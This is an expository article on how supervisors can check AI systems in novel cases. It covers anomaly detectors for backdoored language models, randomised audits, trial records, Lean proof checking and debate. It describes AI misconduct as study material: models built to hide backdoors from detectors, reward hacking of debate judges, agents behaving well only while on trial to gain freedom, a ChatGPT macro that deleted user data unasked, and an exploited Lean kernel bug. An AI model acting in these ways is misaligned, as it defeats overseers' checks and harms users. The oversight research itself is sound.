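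One approach applies the Mahalanobis distance to a model's internal activity. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tests this on models trained to answer truthfully when a question contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. The detector learns what is normal from Alice's easy questions, then has to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. This is a realistic test because people can often vouch for a model's behaviour only on easy cases.

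An attacker can train a model so that its internal activity looks normal even when it misbehaves. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore look at something else. They ask whether the model's behaviour on trusted examples can explain its behaviour on a new case:

1. They make small random changes to the model's internal numbers, which produces many slightly different copies.
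2. For each copy, they measure how much less likely the model's original output has become, both for the new case and for each trusted example.
3. They calculate how closely the measurements for the new case and each trusted example rise and fall together, and usually take the average correlation as the score. A low score counts as an anomaly.

Suppose three altered copies of a model have errors of 1, 3 and 2 on a trusted photo of an aeroplane. Their errors on another ordinary aeroplane might be 2, 6 and 4, which have a correlation of 1 with the first set because the same changes damage both answers. Their errors on a photo with the checkerboard might be 5, 4 and 6, which have a correlation of −0.5 with the first set because the answer depends on other parts of the model.

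The method worked well on backdoors. In language models, its AUC was at least 0.98 for each type tested, including in models built to hide their internal activity. On image classifiers, it averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of defences, and the next best method averaged 0.83.

Backdoors are easier to study than natural misconduct because researchers plant them and know which cases they affect. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think the technique may suit low-stakes uses but needs to improve before it is used in high-stakes ones.

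An alarm also shows only that the process was unusual. Keenan and colleagues' method also flagged unfamiliar but innocent images, so someone still has to work out what happened. The method probably can't detect an unintended aim that was present all along. The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level instead of looking for the coin used the same process in every trusted level, so by this measure its behaviour with a moved coin could look normal.

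### Outcomes that come late or never

Once a supervisor knows that a kind of case is new, the next step is to collect outcomes, which often take a while to arrive. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured, in a real fraud detection system, how long it took to block a card after the first fraud on it. Only 1% of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day. A large majority were blocked within a week to ten days, but cardholders report some frauds weeks later.

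The delay has some use. More than 90% of the compromised cards had another transaction within a day, and Nguyen and colleagues detected fraud more accurately when they also used the transactions that came afterwards. A payment in a foreign country looks suspicious alone, but much less so if the next three payments come from the same area. Similarly, a monitor could judge an AI agent's odd action better after seeing what the agent did next, provided the action can still be undone.

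Other outcomes never arrive, because the check's decisions determine which ones anyone sees. If a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. Suppose a check approves 600 of 1,000 code changes of a new type and refuses 400. Twelve of the approved changes turn out to be faulty. The share of good changes that the check refused could be anywhere from 0%, if all the refused changes were faulty, to 40% (400 of 988), if none were. Recording more approvals and refusals in the same way would not show where in that range the true figure lies.

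One partial remedy is to fill in the missing outcomes with the model's own probabilities. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and Ribeiro de Faria, 2026) shows that the remaining bias depends on how accurate those probabilities are. When labels were late rather than missing, the correction recovered the share of bad cases caught in some real datasets, but only partly corrected the estimate of the share of alarms that were right. It is likely to work worst for novel cases, because a model's probabilities are least reliable there.

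A *randomised audit* collects the missing outcomes. The supervisor picks some cases at random, including ones with confident verdicts, and finds out whether each verdict was right. For the code changes, engineers could run 40 of the 400 refused changes in a sealed-off copy of the system. If 30 worked, roughly 300 of the refused changes were good, and the check refused about a third of all good work. The choice has to be random because results from only the most suspicious cases are a poor guide to the others.

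Random audits use checks that could have gone to riskier cases. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 12 million card transactions. Investigators could check only 100 cards a day, out of about 200,000 daily transactions. When 5 of the 100 checks went to random transactions instead of the riskiest ones, the system became significantly worse at detecting fraud. It did better when the researchers used all 100 checks on the riskiest transactions and labelled 1,000 random ones as genuine without checking them. That raised the share of correct alerts by 5.8%. This works because only about 1 in 500 transactions is fraudulent, so nearly all of the assumed labels are right. Someone supervising a new kind of case can't safely assume labels this way, because they don't yet know whether most of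 the cases are harmless.

### When audits justify automation

In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (August 2026), Deng asks how much audit evidence a company needs before it lets software approve or block payments without human review. Deng first proves that past outcomes alone can't answer the question.

No rule based only on what the company has observed so far can guarantee that the current fraud rate among approved payments is below any limit short of 100%. The same observations could occur whether none or all of the payments that the software is about to approve are fraudulent, and the company would make the same decision in both cases. The case where all of them are fraudulent is far-fetched, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how quickly fraud can change.

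Deng's rule makes that assumption explicit. The company chooses a limit on the error rate and declares the fastest rate, L, at which the risk might rise. The software may approve payments below a given fraud score only if

upper bound from audits + L × average age of the audited outcomes ≤ limit

The upper bound allows for sampling error and for the number of thresholds and dates tested. Collecting audits over a longer period lowers this bound but makes the audits older on average. If no threshold meets the rule, people review everything.

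In one example from the paper, the company had 6,643 audited payments, of which 85 (1.28%) were fraudulent. The upper bound was 1.906%, which was 0.094 percentage points below the 2% limit, so the software could approve low-scoring payments if the company assumed no change. Since the audits were 15.2 days old on average, the software would have lost this permission if the company had allowed for a rise of more than about 0.006 points a day. The software approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments, and 41 of these (1.48%) were fraudulent.

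Deng tested the rule on three public datasets by hiding the known labels and revealing them as simulated, delayed audits:

| | Online payments | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on fraud among approved cases | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Actual fraud among approved cases | 1.4% | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| Automated, assuming no change | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Reviewed by people, assuming no change | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
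| Automated if risk may rise by 2.5% of the limit per period | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |

The automated and reviewed shares add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated cases. A period is a day for online payments, an hour for card payments and about two weeks for Bitcoin, so the columns in the last row aren't directly comparable. When Deng allowed the risk to rise by 10% of the limit per period, the rule permitted no automation in any of the three datasets.

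Auditing more cases can reduce people's work, up to a point. In a related set of tests on online payments, people reviewed 27.0% of cases when the audit rate was 5% and 23.2% when it was 10%, because the additional evidence allowed more automation. At 30% they reviewed 37.6%, because the audits themselves had become the main source of work.

Almost everything depends on L, but the data couldn't supply a value for it. Deng tried to bound past changes in risk, but the audits were so sparse that the typical bound was 8 to 16 times the risk limit. Someone therefore has to choose a value. In a simulation, when the actual risk was slightly above the limit, a company that wrongly assumed no change gave unsafe permission up to 99.96% of the time, compared with at most 4% when it used the correct value. With a value 50% too high, the rate was below 0.1%, but the company also almost never permitted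 safe automation.

The audits in these tests were always correct, and Deng did not test the rule with real investigators. This limitation matters more for AI oversight than for payments. A bank eventually learns about most fraud, but an engineer who audits an agent's work may approve the same subtle mistake that the check missed.

### What a clean record proves

The easiest record to interpret is one without any failures. Suppose each case has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others. The probability of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, set this to 5%:

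(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to −ln(0.05) ÷ n, or 2.996/n, so n cases without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n at 95% confidence. The new runbooks at Meta would therefore need about 300 incident-free changes to rule out an incident rate above 1%. The bound means that if the rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that also depends on how likely a low rate was beforehand.

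In October 2026, for example, Utah let an AI from a company called Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne as part of a trial. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists it as one of three new medical AI pilots in the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months from launch. It relaxes certain rules for the company and states that this is not an endorsement.

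*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that oversight in the pilot loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The table shows what the record would prove in two hypothetical cases, one where physicians found no errors and one where they found a single error.

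| Patients reviewed | Upper bound with no errors | Upper bound with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

An error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 errors among 10,000 patients. That may be acceptable if an error means a cream that doesn't work, but not if it means a serious injury. Ruling out an injury rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no such injuries. Restricting the AI to a short list of skin treatments probably makes serious harm rarer than the first 500 reviews could prove.

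The bounds also depend on several assumptions:

- **Physicians recognise every error.** If they notice only half, the bounds with no errors double to about 6% and 1.2%. A physician who has just approved 90 good prescriptions may also look less closely at the next one.
- **Errors are visible at the time of review.** A bad reaction three weeks later would not appear in the record when the physician signs off.
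- **Patients are comparable and errors independent.** One misunderstanding about a particular skin condition would affect every patient who has it.
- **The AI stays the same.** After a major update, the first 500 patients would be partly a record of a different system.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, requires more evidence in one respect. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% of later ones at random. If they found no errors in the first 250, that would bound the error rate at 1.2% for that class only, so a good record with one class doesn't earn permission for another. The random sample is the kind of audit Deng recommends, though at 10% it takes about 3,000 renewals to collect 300 audits.

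A renewal is also an easier case because a doctor has already chosen the drug for that patient, whereas the acne AI makes the original choice. Even so, in April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the renewal pilot (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

### Users' reactions as evidence

A trial tests for errors that its designers thought of. After release, a model is used in situations that nobody planned for, and its users may be the first to notice that something is wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses their reactions to find such problems. Reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for ones in which the user's mood got worse. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something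 wrong that might explain the change, and group similar problems together.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but the request didn't make clear whether that meant certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or making a backup, and the user lost all of their data. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without the user's complaint.

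The method can find problems that nobody specified in advance. It used only conversations to reproduce known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. More capable models were also better at finding problems in a test where human experts had rated how serious each problem was.

A search limited to conversations where the user's mood worsened can miss most violations, even if violations are twice as likely in those conversations. Suppose the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and ChatGPT breaks a rule in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations, 10 violations would occur where the mood worsened and 95 where it didn't, so the search would miss about nine tenths of them.

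The failures the search misses are unlikely to be random. A user who receives flattery or a confident wrong answer may leave happier. People often ask about things they don't know, so they can't tell that the answer is wrong. A security flaw in working code may go unnoticed for years. Other failures harm someone outside the conversation. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT gave a user step-by-step advice on making a girl cry, and the search found it only because the user became anxious too. When an agent works alone overnight, there may be no user reaction to find.

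Some of the failures that the reasoning models found seemed imperceptible to users. This is encouraging because it shows that the models judge a conversation's content as well as its mood. But they examined these conversations because the mood had worsened for some reason. Checking a random sample of conversations with contented users would catch some of the failures that this selection misses, just as random audits do for payments. OpenAI uses mood only to decide where to look, which is sensible because a model trained to keep users happy might learn to hide its mistakes from them.

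### Where a trial record fails

Some actions can't be tried out first. An agent that moves a company's only customer database to a new system gets one attempt, and if it fails, its record starts with a disastrous failure. Engineers can rehearse the move on copies, and 300 clean rehearsals would bound the failure rate at 1% if the copies behaved exactly like the original. Copies that accurate are harder to build for more unusual actions.

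Later cases may also differ unintentionally from those in the trial. Suppose 1 in 100 acne patients has a condition that makes one of the treatments unsafe. About 5 of the first 500 patients would have it. If the AI handled all 5 correctly, its error rate for such patients could still be as high as 45%, although the upper bound on its overall error rate is 0.6%. Success makes this problem worse for AI agents, because supervisors give agents with good records harder work and more access, and the agents then need a new record for that work.

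An operator can also repeat a trial until the agent passes. An agent with an error rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of handling 100 cases without an error. If its operator can relaunch it under a new name after every failure, as fraudsters do with disposable pseudonyms, 20 attempts give about a 62% chance of at least one clean record. A supervisor therefore needs to know how many trials the operator ran, including any it abandoned.

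Finally, the AI may behave well because it is on trial. Models sometimes recognise tests, and an AI could easily notice this one if a physician approves every prescription. If a trustworthy agent and one that is waiting for more freedom would both complete the trial without an incident, Goldman's likelihood ratio is 1. In that case, 500 clean cases show that the agent is competent but don't show whether it is trustworthy.

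Random audits after the trial help, as long as the agent can't tell which actions people will check. If people check 10% of its actions, they have a 90% chance of catching an agent that misbehaves 22 times, but only a 10% chance of catching one that misbehaves once. If the action was irreversible, an audit can catch it only after the damage is done.

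## Checks that work without a history

A supervisor deciding on an irreversible action can't wait for a record to build up, and an audit afterwards comes too late. The supervisor has to base the decision on the case itself or on new evidence they can gather on the spot.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics has the most reliable check that works without a history. A *proof checker* is a program that takes a statement and a proof, both written as code, and accepts or rejects the proof. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small component called the kernel checks each step and accepts it only if one of a fixed set of logical rules allows it.

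Suppose someone wants to prove that the square of every even number is even. An even number n equals k + k for some whole number k. So n² = n × (k + k) = n × k + n × k, which is again a number added to itself. Each equals sign needs a rule that justifies it, such as the rule for multiplying out brackets. If the author had written n² = k² + k² instead, no rule would allow the step and the kernel would reject the proof. The author's name isn't an input, so a famous mathematician and an AI with a terrible record get the same verdict on the same code. (Lean also lets authors leave gaps to fill in later or add assumptions of their own, so whoever runs the check has to confirm that the finished proof does neither.)

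The method works on enormous proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of that theorem in 11 days. It also works on proofs of previously unproved results. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, there was no reference answer, because the problem had been open since 1859. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people who rushed to check the proof turned to con-leche, a Lean proof checker that Breitner had just created.

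The kernel can't check whether a statement means what its readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. The statement is false, though it looks right, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel accepts the proof and people believe that it establishes something stronger.

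Readers can also overestimate how much the code covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that have it doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one case, the code proves a corollary rather than the paper's main result, which settles a question from 1960.

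Checking a statement can take a lot of work, so people may rely on earlier checks. Mathematicians trust the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, because experts have read them carefully. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem famous for its long proof, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them in a newer library written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups.

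A formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and found that they don't correspond. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. The formal theorem still holds, but readers of the written proof may learn an argument that nobody has checked. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, also found that some intermediate results in Claude's proof of the theorem differ from those in the cited papers, though none of the differences examined revealed a mathematical error.

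The checker can have faults. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published code, written with AI assistance, that Lean accepted as a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. The code exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. As Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), it also passed a week-old version of an independent checker, nanoda, because of a second, unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because it had copied that part of the kernel's design. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the report.

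Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is sceptical about second checkers. Its author knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two different bugs, so independent checkers still help if people keep them up to date. Lean now comes with several, including con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, under close supervision, wrote a proof that con-leche can't accept a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, and bugs in the software that compiles con-leche could still affect it, so users still have to trust some older programs. Breitner hasn't yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without someone asking it to, which is reassuring, but this evidence is a track record and a fairly short one.

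### The lattice results

A correct proof can also leave open whether a result matters in practice. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on *lattice cryptography*, which protects data with hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Unreleased Claude models had produced the results, with proofs in Lean. One paper describes a new quantum attack on the type of lattice behind two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Chrome and Safari already support ML-KEM (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*), so a practical attack would affect very many people.

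Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) reports that Anthropic had shared drafts with the US government and independent cryptographers two weeks earlier. On the same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking the current standards.

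The theorem is about how the cost of an attack grows as a size called the degree, n, gets larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes n^(20 × log₂ n):

| Degree n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2¹²⁸⁰ steps |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ steps | 2⁵¹²⁰ steps |

The new attack is much better on the huge lattice but much worse on the small one. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a fixed degree of 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more components of that size. CIRG estimates that the real attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the weakest settings.

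Lean confirmed that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but people had to judge almost everything else. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) warns that formal correctness doesn't show that the code matches every published claim. The cryptographers, with help from AI models, had to estimate how hard the attack would be at the sizes real systems use, and then guess how it might develop. CIRG expects improvements in the near future but doesn't know whether they will make real systems easier to break. That forecast presumably relies on the history of earlier attacks. CIRG recommends that organisations keep adopting the standards at the highest security level they can support. It also encourages them to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that one discovery is less likely to break everything.

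An attack is easier to judge when people can run it. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) gives the example of an earlier attack that takes a few hours to run against a weakened version of a scheme called HAWK. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key.

A developer could ask an agent to prove that its new database program never loses a record, because that property has an exact meaning. Most of what supervisors want to know about an AI agent is harder to state precisely. For example, nobody can write a formal definition of "does nothing the user would object to".

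### Debate and critique

When nobody can state the goal formally, a supervisor can have one AI look for faults in another's work. In *debate*, two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. Developers can use the verdict directly or as a reward in training. The method assumes that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, because each side benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer that may be wrong.

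In earlier experiments, debate helped most clearly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, so that their quotations gave the judge new information. Results were mixed when the judge could see everything. Supervising a new task is closer to the second situation, since people can usually look at all of the work but can't fully understand it.

In two experiments, debate helped people judge claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Judges picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

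| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The human judges started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate corrected many of these mistakes, but 57.6% accuracy is still only slightly better than guessing. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. In most other settings, debate didn't help the AI judges much either.

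*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's work. One model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two, where judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's opinion to read. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so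 a single critique may be enough and uses much less compute.

The first condition is hard to check in a new field. Elasky and colleagues could compare the critic with the judge because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers has to rely on track record, assuming that a critic who was better on earlier problems is also better on this one.

Training makes oversight harder, because an AI can learn to convince the judge instead of learning to be right, which is a form of *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The trained model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who argues that the solution is wrong. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If six favoured Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25.

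With Alice alone, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the rewards kept rising. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed there for much longer. Training on the real answers reached 77.3%, so Bob closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The steadiness matters more than the two extra points because, on a task without known answers, nobody can see when accuracy has peaked and it is time to stop. But the result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without that limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

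Debate's main weakness is that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Goldman worried that skilled debaters can look better informed than they are. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar concern in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, where 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side's argument had extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or a misleading emphasis on early information. These tricks shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (the true shift could plausibly be 3 to 14), whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The effect may be smaller for ordinary rhetoric, since Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge.

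A judge may not know what counts as good evidence in an unfamiliar science, so rhetoric could have a bigger effect there than in a dispute over an alibi, which most people know how to assess. One partial remedy is to make the debaters narrow their disagreement until it depends on something the judge can check, such as a single line of a calculation. This works best in fields where arguments break down into steps this small.

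### Contradictions and shared mistakes

A supervisor who knows nothing about a subject can still catch some mistakes by checking whether a model accepts both a claim and its opposite. For example, a model that accepts both "Oslo is north of Rome" and "Oslo is south of Rome" must be wrong about one of them.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, to measure how often two models make the same mistake. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and the test can't distinguish them from correct ones. The test therefore proves a shared error rate of at least 6% when the real rate is 10%.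 Training a model to be consistent makes the test less useful, because it can remove the contradictions without removing the errors.

Another approach is to ask several models and see whether they agree. Other people's verdicts on a case are usually a history cue, but a supervisor can collect models' verdicts on demand, even for a case that is a minute old. How much their agreement proves depends on how independent their errors are. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then Gorbett and colleagues give

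chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Take a hard new field in which only 1 in 10 answers is right. Each model accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and for simplicity their errors have the same correlation on both. If one model accepts an answer, there is a 50% chance that it is right. The table shows what happens when a second model accepts it too:

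| Correlation between errors | Both accept a wrong answer | Both accept a right answer | Share of jointly accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 81.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 83.3% | 73% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 84.2% | 69% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 50% |

With independent errors, the second opinion raises the chance from 50% to 90%. With realistic errors, the increase is about half as large. Gorbett and colleagues, using one type of probe, measured average correlations of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

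In their tests, choosing a second model from another family barely helped, although it looks worthwhile in the table. When the two models came from the same family, both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. The table holds each model's accuracy fixed, but real models differ in accuracy, and a more independent partner may also be less accurate.

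Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

independent judges. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

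Legal questions are less ambiguous, and voting did no better there. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Among the models that got a question wrong, 87% on average chose the same wrong option.

The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The models' confidence doesn't reliably reveal shared errors either. In a small test on hard science questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from two companies were often highly confident in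 the wrong answers they shared.

Models learn from much of the same text, so a gap or a popular misconception in that text probably affects all of them. A panel of models judging a new case still depends on this shared text. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find mistakes among the claims that two models both accept. Its AUC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones, where a supervisor would need it most.

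### The Bayesian truth serum

Panels can also go wrong because of how a developer rewards their members. If judges earn more for agreeing with the majority, a judge who spots a subtle fault that most others will miss earns more by keeping quiet. In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a scoring rule called the *Bayesian truth serum*, which rewards honest answers even when nobody knows the truth.

Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

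log(actual share who gave it ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is the geometric mean. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose a code change is equally likely to be seriously faulty or fine. If it is faulty, 40% of reviewers notice a problem, and if it is fine, 10% think they see one. The majority will say "no fault" in both cases, so rewarding reviewers for agreeing with the majority would teach them all to say "no fault".

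A reviewer who sees a problem should put the chance of a real fault at 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%, and so expects 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of the others to report one. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who sees nothing expects 22%. If the change is faulty, 40% report a fault and the average prediction is 26%, so "fault" scores log(0.40 ÷ 0.26) = +0.42. If the change is fine, only 10% report one and "fault" scores −0.83. If everyone else is honest, a reviewer can expect these scores:

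| What the reviewer saw | Says "fault" | Says "no fault" |
|---|---|---|
| A problem | +0.17 | −0.12 |
| Nothing | −0.33 | +0.02 |

Honest reporting earns the highest reward in both rows. It also gives the supervisor a warning, because 40% of reports were "fault" when people had predicted 26%. A majority vote would have approved the change.

The argument requires a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how common faults are and how often reviewers notice them. Their opinions must be independent of one another, given the state of the code, and members with different opinions must expect different answers from the rest of the group. Even then, honesty is only one of the possible stable outcomes.

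AI judges fit these assumptions badly. Nine models equivalent to two independent judges don't make a large group, and several copies of one model are even less independent. The shared starting beliefs usually come from experience with similar cases, which a new field lacks. The serum also rewards honest answers, which can still be wrong. If every judge misses the same fault, they all honestly report that there isn't one, and no scoring rule can recover it from their answers.

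### Hiding history while training a check

Developers can also train an existing check to make better use of the content it is given. DropoutNet did this for recommendations by hiding the history of randomly chosen users and items, and the same idea could apply to reward models and monitors. A reward model's history might include the name of the model that wrote an answer, earlier ratings, or results on similar questions. A monitor's might include the agent's past incidents and the reputations of the websites it uses. In a random share of training cases, the developer would blank these fields, mark them as blank and keep the correct verdict as the target, so that the check could reach that verdict only from the content.

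The fields should be missing in the combinations that occur in real novel cases. For example, a new agent on a familiar task has no track record, but plenty of peer outcomes are available. Blanking each field separately at random would rarely produce a case with no history at all.

Language models raise two further difficulties. First, blanking a field may not hide what was in it. Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could recognise who had written published papers from the text. Second, the verdicts used for training may themselves depend on history. If human reviewers approved weak work because it carried a famous name, a check trained on their verdicts with the names removed will learn to rate weak work as good, or learn to recognise the author's style.

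The gains described earlier were in recommendation and image classification, so they are weak evidence about reward models and monitors. A proper test would train two versions of the same check, hiding the history from only one, and compare them on cases that really have no history. Established cases with their history fields blanked would be a poor substitute for the same reason that Amazon's simulated newcomers were.

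Even complete success would remove only the avoidable loss. In the worked example on code changes, the best possible check has an error of 0.083 for a familiar agent and 0.5 for a new one, however its developers train it, because the code cue alone doesn't contain the missing information. New evidence can lower this minimum error. A second, equally noisy reading of the code would reduce the new agent's error to 0.33 if the two readings' errors were independent, but only to 0.40 if those errors had a correlation of 0.36.
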